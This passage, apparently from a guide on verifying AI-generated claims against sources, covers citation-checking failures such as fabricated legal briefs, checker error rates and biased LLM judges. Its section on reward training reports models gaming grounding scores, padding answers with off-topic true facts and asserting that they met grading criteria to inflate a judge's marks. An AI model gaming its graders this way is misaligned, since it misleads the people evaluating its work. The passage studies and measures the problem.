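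Splitting a text into claims can also hide errors. "The bridge opened late because the steel arrived late" might become two claims: "the bridge opened late" and "the steel arrived late". If a strike caused the delay, both claims could still be true and well supported, since neither includes the false causal link. *SoK* found no criterion in the work it surveyed that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth.

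Researchers have also had models judge directly whether a message misleads. *RCMN* (2026) reports that models given only a claim and its context could often infer how readers would probably interpret a message and what its author intended. They were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when the answer depended on omitted information or on words taken out of context. Selective quotation involves both, so a checker needs the whole source, not just the quoted passage.

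*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini's ratings of misleadingness with verdicts from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. At the chosen cut-off, the model flagged 92% of false and mostly false claims but also flagged 48% of true and mostly true ones. Some of those flags may be correct, because a true claim can mislead, but the PolitiFact verdicts aren't enough to tell which.

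Measuring coverage is a more practical safeguard, because a list of the engineer's main findings would include the pier.

### Real sources with invented meanings

In January 2026, the plaintiffs in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, filed a brief that their lawyer had revised with generative AI. The defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

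Will (2026) confirmed this in the court's order of 1 July 2026 in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, writing that the lawyer had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". The lawyer had insisted in a letter that the authorities he cited "are real" and support his arguments. But the corrected brief cited, for example, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with it. *Perconti* is a real decision from 2002, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle.

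A lookup would find *Perconti*. Once the quotation marks were gone, a text search had no quotation to check, and a program would have been correct to report no false quotations. To find the error, someone had to compare the sentence with the decision. A stricter procedure would require a quotation for every principle that a brief attributes to a case, then test whether the quotation supports the principle.

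Brinsa writes that the court sanctioned the lawyer on 13 November 2026, and that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checks to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

A search for false quotations can miss most of the errors in a legal filing. In a case between Lifetime Well and IBSpot.com, the opposing side flagged one quotation in a motion because it did not exist in the cited opinion. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania read the same motion and found eight instances in which authorities did not support the stated point, came from an irrelevant jurisdiction or contained misquotations.

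A second model's approval of a citation does not replace reading the cited case. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A federal judge sanctioned a Cherry Hill attorney for filing a brief* (2026) describes a lawyer who wrote a brief with one chatbot and used another to verify its citations. The second chatbot approved them, he filed the brief, and the judge sanctioned him $5,000 because it contained invented content. Unless the second chatbot looks up the cases, it is also answering from memory.

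### Claims that nothing contradicts

"Local people had long hoped for a bridge" is hard to refute. No record is likely to show that they hadn't, and no other claim about the bridge depends on it. Such a claim passes any test of consistency, and it can also escape a check against the web. DREAM's factuality score comes from up to 30 of a report's main claims, which a program labels supported, partly supported, contradicted or unverifiable:

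factuality = (supported + ½ × partly supported) ÷ (supported + partly supported + contradicted)

The formula leaves out unverifiable claims. A report with 18 supported claims and two contradicted ones scores 0.90, and adding ten invented claims that nobody can verify doesn't change the score. Replacing the two contradicted claims with vague ones raises it to 1.

Leaving out unverifiable claims is reasonable, since failing to find evidence doesn't make a claim false. But training a model to raise this score could reward vagueness. Reporting the share of unverifiable claims next to the score would reveal that.

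sci2sci takes the opposite approach in Parseltongue, which gives a separate warning for any fact that doesn't interact with others and classes it as hallucinated. This would catch the isolated claim about local people. However, a model can avoid the warning by using an invented fact in a conclusion. If it invents an architect born in 1890 and concludes that he was 41 when the bridge opened, the birth year is no longer isolated. Requiring a quotation is the better defence here.

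### Errors that sources copy from one another

Agreement among sources is strong evidence only if they are independent. Suppose each of three sources has a 5% chance of giving a particular wrong price for a bridge. If they are independent, all three will give it once in 8,000 cases (0.05³). If two of them copied the third, all three will give it once in 20.

Three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited preprints about bixonimania, a fake disease, as genuine in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. Until it was retracted, the paper could have satisfied a checker that required a second source or a peer-reviewed one. But the paper added no evidence of its own that the disease existed, and its reference list would have led a reader back to the preprints.

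The web also contains pages that models wrote. The Slop, which describes itself as an AI newsroom, published an account of the bixonimania hoax. The article may be accurate, and it lists its sources, so a checker can go to those instead. If a page doesn't disclose that a model wrote it, a checker may compare one model's claim with another's and count the match as support, even though both models could have learned the same error from the same web pages.

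### False claims with matching citations

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested whether a citation check would detect false claims when the cited sources supported them. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, each with a true claim citing a reliable page and a false claim citing a page chosen to support it. They started with the 15 true claims and replaced a growing share of them with the false versions.

Two programs scored each set. The first, from DeepResearch Bench, compared each claim with its cited page. The second, DREAM's factuality check, ignored the citations and worked in three steps.

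1. It wrote neutral search queries, such as "current inflation rate" instead of "inflation dropped to 2%", so as not to favour pages that agreed with the claim.
2. It collected passages that supported the claim and passages that opposed it.
3. A language model read both sets of passages and gave a verdict.

The citation score stayed near 100% even when every claim was false. The factuality score fell almost linearly as the share of false claims rose.

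The researchers picked pages that would pass, so the first result follows from the design. It shows that such errors are possible, which a single pair could have shown, but it does not show how common they are in real reports.

The second result is more informative, though it comes from an easy test. Many of the false claims are famous myths, such as that people use only 10% of their brains, that humans lived alongside dinosaurs, and that the Earth is flat. Many web pages refute them, and the model giving the verdicts had probably learned the right answers in training. A false opening date for an obscure bridge would be much harder to catch. The test also has only 15 such claims, so even if the check caught them all, its true miss rate on similar claims could be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence).

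Some pairs are also less clear than the myths. One false claim, from a 2019 study, is that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity. Its true counterpart is that illicit activity accounts for less than 1% of cryptocurrency transaction volume. Ben Avraham and colleagues call this a direct contradiction, but the first figure is a share of the number of bitcoin transactions, and the second is a share of the value moved in all cryptocurrencies several years later. They could both be right, like the annual and quarterly growth figures in Parseltongue's revenue example. Another false claim, that the Moon landings were staged, cites a page on *Time*'s website. If that page only describes what conspiracy theorists believe, it doesn't support the claim, and a good citation check should have rejected it.

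An outside check depends on the search program, the pages it finds and the model that reads them. Ben Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of pages can bias the result. Their method works well when the web contains a correction and the search ranks it highly. Before the bixonimania hoax was exposed, a neutral search for the disease might have found the two fake studies and very little to contradict them.

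### True claims that fail

Checks also reject true claims, most often because the chosen source doesn't mention them. An archive of fact-checks, for example, is a poor source for confirming claims because most true ones will be missing from it. Fact-checkers choose claims that are prominent, spreading quickly and possible to check, which favours false ones. *Fact-check?* (2026) analysed 118,112 claims that 39 English-language organisations had checked between 1995 and 2025. Only 8.0% of the verdicts were "true" or "mostly true", although roughly half of the social media posts that users questioned were accurate.

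A true claim can also fail because it has no citation. Ben Avraham and colleagues scored three research agents out of 100 on factuality and on citation integrity. Citation integrity is the harmonic mean of the share of claims that have a citation and the share of cited claims that their sources support.

| Research agent | Citation integrity | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 15.92 | 44.64 |
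| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 4.78 | 58.15 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 1.03 | 55.09 |

Of three agents built on different models, the one with the best citations had the lowest factuality. Three agents are too few to establish a general pattern. But a rule that deletes every uncited claim would remove nearly everything the other two wrote, including many claims that a web search supports. Checking uncited claims with a web search before deleting them would keep the true ones.

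Conclusions that no single passage states are harder to check. If Ellis dates the bridge to 1931 and a newspaper dates the town hall to 1934, then the bridge is older, though neither source compares them. A checker that reads one passage at a time will reject that conclusion. Giving it both passages together fixes this case, but the risk of rejection grows with the number of passages. If a conclusion needs four passages and the checker has an independent 95% chance of correctly accepting each passage, it will accept all four only 81% of the time.

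Some true conclusions depend on a whole collection. Supporting the claim "No other bridge on the lower Wend opened in the 1930s" requires a complete list of the river's bridges, and no quotation can show that a list is complete. The writer should say which list they used and how they searched it, so that a reader can repeat the search.

Strict rules against invention make these errors more common. Parseltongue warns about isolated facts, so it would also flag a true, accurately quoted statement that the bridge was once painted green if nothing else in the text depended on the bridge's colour.

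### When detection is impossible in theory

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program could learn from examples to detect false output. They start with a finite or infinite list of possible worlds, one of which is real. Each world is the set of statements that are true in it. They treat the model as the set of statements it can output, and it hallucinates if any of those statements is false in the real world.

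A detector receives true statements one at a time and eventually receives every true statement. It can also check whether a given statement is true in a given world and whether the model would produce it. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its verdict on the model is correct and never changes again.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a program can learn to detect a language model's false statements from examples of true ones only when some program could use the same examples to identify the real world from a list of possible worlds. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin studied this identification problem between the 1960s and 1980, and it has no solution for most infinite lists.

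Suppose, for example, that a model states that a bridge is open in year 1, in year 2 and so on for ever. The model is always right if the bridge never closes, but wrong about later years if the bridge closes after a particular year. The detector sees that the bridge was open in years 1 to 50, then sees only repeats of those years. The bridge may have closed after year 50, so the detector must eventually decide that the model hallucinates. Then year 51 appears, and the same problem recurs because the bridge may have closed after that year instead. If the bridge never closes, the examples can arrive in an order that keeps the detector returning to the wrong verdict for ever.

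Karbasi and colleagues' example is wrong. They state that no detector exists when the possible worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. But if the real world is the multiples of 6, then 6 will eventually appear. From then on, the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen is 6, which identifies the world. The error does not affect the proofs.

Labelled errors make detection possible. If the detector is told that "the bridge is open in year 51" is false, it can immediately report that the model hallucinates. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for any list of worlds when every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label. Their method keeps a list of the statements labelled false and reports a hallucination as soon as the model would produce one of them. Until then, it reports that the model does not hallucinate, and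 there is no limit on how long that report can be wrong. The method also does not generalise from known errors to new ones. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and what happens if some are wrong.

How far these results apply to source checking depends on their assumptions. The detector has unlimited computing time, its examples contain no errors, and every statement is plainly true or false. These conditions are easier than real ones, which makes the impossibility result stronger and the positive result weaker. But the model also receives no prompts, and the detector has to judge everything the model could output. Source checking is a much narrower task, such as deciding whether page 42 supports a date, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. A source that contradicts a claim also serves the same purpose as a labelled error, if the source is right.

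Karbasi and colleagues suggest that their results explain why training on human feedback has been essential to making models reliable. The proofs give a reason to collect examples of errors, but they don't show that training on people's fallible ratings produces a reliable detector.

### The claim to eliminate hallucinations

Parseltongue's *Knowledge as Code*, the front page of the project's documentation, states without qualification that the language "eliminates LLM hallucinations". In its FAQ, sci2sci says only that the language eliminates claims that have no source or no connection to anything else, and finds claims that produce contradictions. This does not cover false or one-sided claims that have a source, such as a selective quotation or a claim copied from a mistaken book, an outdated page or another model's article. The FAQ's narrower claim therefore excludes four of the six ways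 past the checks.

Even the narrower promise goes beyond the evidence. sci2sci argues that eliminating hallucinations must be possible because its software does it. The software shows that some ungrounded claims can be flagged, but "eliminate" means that none gets through, yet version 0.2.0, as documented, would accept the revenue figure of 51 with a quotation giving $15 million. sci2sci replies to a similar objection that a false rule such as 2 + 2 = 5 would conflict with many other rules. That works for arithmetic, where the other rules already exist, but a wrong revenue figure may not conflict with anything.

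sci2sci also states that no system could provide more guarantees, with "only Gödel and Halting above us". Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with a computable list of axioms, if it includes basic arithmetic, contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. The halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable, is to determine for every program and input whether the program will ever stop. Both limits apply to a language as flexible as Parseltongue, but they don't explain the errors described here. Searching a document for a quotation always finishes, and so does comparing a recorded value of 51 with the 15 in its quotation. Adding that comparison would give users one more guarantee, so version 0.2.0 had not reached the limit of what is possible. Whether a company's report is accurate is a question about the company's accounts, which neither theorem addresses.

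### Whether partial checks raise the cost of fabrication

Parseltongue's developer argues more convincingly that imperfect checks still make deception harder. Crude lies usually lack a source or contradict something, and the developer argues that the difficulty of keeping a deception consistent and grounded grows exponentially. This is partly right, because an invented claim has to fit with all the others. Ten claims form 45 pairs and 40 claims form 780, but this growth is quadratic, which is much slower than exponential. Someone who keeps the inventions vague, or takes them all from one false but consistent source, avoids most of the work of making them fit.

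The best evidence comes from claims about numbers. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with data from company filings. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. VeriFin accepted none of 600 false claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92 (1% to 15%). This result suggests that the true rate at which it accepts false claims of the same kind is probably below 0.5%. A checker that rejected every claim would get the same result, so choosing such a tool also requires knowing how many correct claims it accepts. The link checker that Rao and colleagues tested provides similar evidence for web addresses.

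These results are about stopping false claims, and there is less reason to think that checks discourage people from making them. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* found no clear change in what users posted after others corrected them, though a study can miss a small effect. The lawyer who relied on two chatbots did so after paying $2,500 for errors in earlier AI-written briefs.

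When a check catches an error, the writer may also repeat it in a form that the check doesn't cover. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, after objections to invented quotations, the plaintiffs' second brief had fewer quotation marks but made the same false claims about the law. A program that only searches for quotations would have passed it. The plaintiffs' lawyer still faced consequences, because the defendants read the cases again and reported the remaining errors.

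## Measuring the checker's own errors

Even with the right source, a checker can pass a false claim or flag a sound one. To measure how often it does, people label a sample of claims as supported or unsupported, and a tester compares the checker's verdicts with their labels:

detection rate = unsupported claims flagged ÷ all unsupported claims

false-alarm rate = supported claims flagged ÷ all supported claims

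Suppose a checker has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It checks 1,000 claims about bridges, of which 50 are fabricated and 950 are supported.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Supported | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged claims (32%) are fabricated, so an editor who deleted every flagged claim would lose about two sound claims for each fabrication removed. Five fabrications remain among the 860 claims that pass. The checker is still useful because an editor can find 45 of the 50 fabrications by reading 140 claims instead of 1,000.

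Overall accuracy would be a poor summary. The checker judges 900 claims correctly, or 90%, while a program that passed everything would judge 950 correctly. As with failed searches for references, a flag is more likely to be correct when fabrications are common. If 400 of the 1,000 claims were fabricated, about 86% of the same checker's flags would be correct.

Most checkers produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off below which a claim fails. A stricter cut-off catches more unsupported claims but also fails more supported ones. AUROC measures performance without a chosen cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen supported claim scores above a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC is useful for comparing checkers, but anyone using a checker still needs to know its two error rates at the chosen cut-off.

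### Recovering the true rate

The checker in the example flags 14% of claims, nearly three times the real share of fabrications. A tester who knows its error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

(0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that act as judges. They point out that the raw rate can be too high or too low. If 80% of the claims were fabricated, this checker would flag only 74%.

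The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because the error rates come from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the estimate is:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*s* + *r*² *d*(1 − *d*)/*u*] ÷ (*d* − *f*)²

Here *p* is the flagged rate among *n* claims, *r* is the estimated true rate, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The labelled sample contains *s* supported and *u* unsupported claims. With 100 of each, the 95% margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 0% to 12.5%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which applies to the 95% of claims estimated to be supported. Labelling 180 supported and 20 unsupported claims instead would cut the margin to about six points. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first to find the best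 split.

People could label 200 randomly chosen claims, count the fabrications, and get a margin of error of about three percentage points without a checker. In this example, then, the checker is good for finding fabrications but poor for counting them. It becomes better at counting when its error rates are already well known, because it can then be run on many more claims with little extra effort.

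Those error rates can differ between the models being judged, so reusing one set of rates can give misleading results. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions. The difference between its detection and false-alarm rates was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The correction formula divides by the difference between the two rates, so a small difference magnifies any error in them.

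Another method, which used labelled answers from each model separately, identified the right leader but estimated its lead at 14.9 points. The test used exam questions rather than checks of whether a source supports a claim, but the same problem could arise with any judge that is less accurate on one model's writing than on another's.

Correcting for a judge's errors can change the measured gap between models. When Cheng and colleagues tested their judge for questions about images, it detected 78.3% of contradictions and raised false alarms in 17.7% of cases without one. The judge had flagged 35.3% of GPT-5's responses and 41.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If these error rates apply equally to both models' full responses, the corrected figures are about 29% and 39%, and GPT-5's lead grows from six percentage points to ten.

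### Ambiguous and wrong labels

These calculations assume that people's labels are correct, but even a few wrong labels can distort the result when fabrications are rare. Suppose the labellers identify all 50 fabrications but also mark 19 of the 950 supported claims (2%) as fabricated. A perfect checker would then seem to miss 19 of 69 fabrications, and its measured detection rate would be 72%.

Testers can estimate how reliable the labels are by having two people label the same claims. The simple share of matching labels is too generous when one label is much more common. If two people each mark 90% of claims as supported at random, they will agree on 82% by luck (0.9² + 0.1²). *Kappa* corrects for this:

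kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by luck) ÷ (1 − agreement by luck)

If the two people agree on 91% of claims, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from 14 test sets, each pairing a document with a statement. Four language models judged every example. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 344 examples where a model disagreed with the label and three further model judges approved its reasoning.

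| Finding | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong. | 117 | 6.7% |
| The example was ambiguous. | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong. | 68 | 3.9% |

The researchers also found it hard to agree. Their verdicts initially matched on only 52.4% of the examples, and they rechecked 171 cases to rule out slips. Some cases were ambiguous because they depended on the reader's background knowledge. For example, a document about the Red Devils supports a statement about Manchester United only if the reader recognises the nickname. Other cases depended on how precise the match had to be, such as whether "1000.3" supports "1000".

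The combined 16% applies only to the examples left after Seo and colleagues used a model to remove about 42% of the original test sets as unverifiable or ambiguous. They didn't check most of the remaining labels by hand.

After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small model trained to check support, fell from second place to fifth among nine checkers. Some of that fall may come from the cleaning procedure. They looked for wrong labels only where at least one of four large language models disagreed with the label, so they could not find a wrong label that all four accepted. They left those four models out of the ranking, but the other large models may make similar judgements, which would favour them over MiniCheck.

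Testers should therefore keep ambiguous claims as a separate group and report how many there are. Showing a judge what the labellers consider support also helps. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved all but one of the language models that Seo and colleagues tested.

### No single scorer for every dataset

A checker can do well on one labelled set and fail on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers on 1,610 sentences from AI-written answers. People had labelled whether the cited evidence supported each sentence. The table gives AUROC for four of the scorers and for Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers prompted to rate support from 0 to 1 on a smaller sample.

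| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

None of the eight automatic scorers was close to the best on all four datasets. The entailment model did best on short claims but was little better than guessing on long answers. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, did best on long answers.

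The entailment model may have failed on LFQA because the evidence there is long, averaging 321 words, though Ding and colleagues could not isolate this cause. Long answers alone don't explain the failure, since the same model was the best scorer on HAGRID, which also has long answers but uses short quotations as evidence. The results don't count against entailment models in general, because one with different training scored 0.72 on LFQA.

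For a team without labels of its own, labeling a sample of the claims it will check is safer than choosing the scorer with the best average on other people's datasets. Ding and colleagues tested the second approach by choosing a scorer on three datasets and testing it on the fourth. On average, the chosen scorer's AUROC was 0.172 below that of the best one. With MiniCheck on every dataset, the gap would have been only 0.044, but nobody could have known that in advance from three datasets.

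The prompted language model always scored well above chance, from 0.73 to 0.92. But it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 72 of 480 items (15%). If those items count as 0.5, its range drops to 0.71–0.89, and it no longer beats the entailment model on short claims. The comparison may also be unfair to the language model, which might score higher with complete passages. The program cut the evidence off at 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words, which is less than the average passage in LFQA.

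### Using one language model to check another

If both models learned the same falsehood, the judge will approve the writer's mistake. A judge can also misread the source or fill a gap from memory. One way to address these problems is to give the judge a much smaller task. Ordinary programs can look up references and match quotations, so the judge only has to decide whether a passage supports a claim. That should be easier than deciding whether the claim is true without a source.

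*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that judges did better when they could see the source document. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound items passed, for which guessing scores 0.5. Judges without the document scored at most 0.587, and judges with it scored at least 0.775. In another comparison in the paper, Opus without the source had an F1 of 0.217, while Gemini with the source had 0.336. Access to the source mattered more than the choice of judge. But the task is still hard even with the source, since the best judge reached an F1 of only 0.476.

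Plenty of evidence shows that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When used as judges, the models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer.

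Those judges answered the questions from their own knowledge, so supplying a passage should remove part of the problem, but it doesn't remove all of it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are built to make decisions against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to reason at length. Shared training could explain this, as could conventions that the human raters followed but that were missing from the written criteria.

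The same uncertainty affects a result from Ding and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 claims with the evidence supplied. The two models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) and much less with people (about 0.47). The models may make the same errors, or some of the human labels may be wrong, as Seo and colleagues found in other datasets. In either case, agreement between two models is weak evidence that a verdict is right. If the checker in the 1,000-claim example misses five fabrications, an independent second checker with the same detection rate would probably catch four or five of them, but one that tends to make the same errors as the first might catch none.

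A language model is therefore a reasonable choice for judging support, as long as people measure its errors on the claims in question. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how to get content into AI-written answers, recommends using different model families to write and judge. It also recommends not telling the judge which version of a system it is grading, and having people label a sample that covers each kind of case.

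### What happens when a score becomes a training target

A developer can use a grounding score as a *reward* in reinforcement learning, so that the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B. A program called VeriScore split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. The full reward had three parts:

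reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ*·*R*

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims, so the first part is roughly the supported share. The second part rewards detail. *R* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. *λ* and *μ* are the weights on detail and preference.

| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
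|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Supported share | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Supported share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Supported share and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest supported share wrote the least useful answers. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Each fact passed the check, but almost none answered the question. Replacing the detail reward with the preference reward largely fixed this, but lowered the supported share by about six points.

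Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding only the share of claims that are supported can make answers much shorter, since an answer with one safe claim scores 100%. That didn't happen here, possibly because the +1 in the formula gives a single correct claim 0.5 and fifty correct claims 0.98. Other versions of the score may not have this protection.

Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results. They used different models for training and final evaluation, but both relied on VeriScore's method, so the trained model may partly have learned what VeriScore accepts.

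A model can also learn to write text that inflates the judge's scores. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on a judge's scores increasingly included statements that its answers met the grading criteria, even when the requested derivation was missing. The judge could still give these answers high marks. Grading them again with an instruction not to reward such statements lowered the scores.

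A checker's error rates may change after a model is trained against its score. Suppose the checker misses 10% of fabrications, mostly vague ones. Training discourages the kinds it catches but not the vague ones, so it will catch a smaller share of the new model's fabrications. The developer needs a fresh labelled sample after training, and preferably a second checker that was not used in the reward.

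Measuring only whether answers are correct won't show how training changed them. Ding and colleagues trained a small model with a reward for grounding, which changed 90% of its 948 answers. The share of correct answers stayed at 30%, and the number of citations hardly changed. They don't claim that grounding improved, and those two measures could not show whether it did.

### What to report

A single average can hide a serious failure. On the FACTS Leaderboard, which averages four tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.1 and GPT-5 scored 61.8. But on the web search test, GPT-5 scored 77.7 and Gemini scored 63.9, which matters to anyone choosing a model for research. Averaging the measures of source checking would be even more misleading, because a checker that always answers "supported" scores 100% on invariance and 0% on responsiveness, for an average of 50%, even though it checks nothing. An average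 also lets better coverage offset more fabrication, which few readers would accept.

Fiedler recommends stating whether a result is raw or corrected, how many labels the correction used, and what the confidence interval covers. The template below states all three, using invented results for one model's answers about bridges.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Text checked | 1,000 claims from 100 answers, with the model's name and version |
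| Source and date | The town's bridge records, copied on 2 March 2026 |
| Claim-splitting rule | One property or relation per claim, leaving out questions and hypothetical examples |
| Checker | Name, version, full instructions and cut-off |
| Claims flagged (raw) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |
| Claims without a verdict | None |
| Unsupported claims, counted by people | 10 of 200 chosen at random (5%; 95% range 3% to 9%) |
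| Citation precision and recall | 0.75 and 0.60 |
| Coverage | 0.50, from a list of 12 relevant facts per answer |
| Logical consistency | Three contradictions with no claims in common |
| Invariance | 3% of verdicts changed when only the wording did |
| Responsiveness | 90% of verdicts changed when the evidence did |
| Detection rate | 9 of 10 (90%; 95% range 60% to 98%) |
| False-alarm rate | 19 of 190 (10%; 95% range 6% to 15%) |
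| Labels | Two people per claim, kappa 0.75; nine further claims set aside as ambiguous |

The ranges are calculated as if each claim were independent. If errors cluster in a few answers, the tester should recalculate the ranges by resampling whole answers, which will usually widen them. The detection rate is the least certain figure in the table because a random sample of 200 claims contained only ten unsupported ones. Planting another 90 fabrications in the text would narrow its range, but they may be easier to spot than those the model invents.
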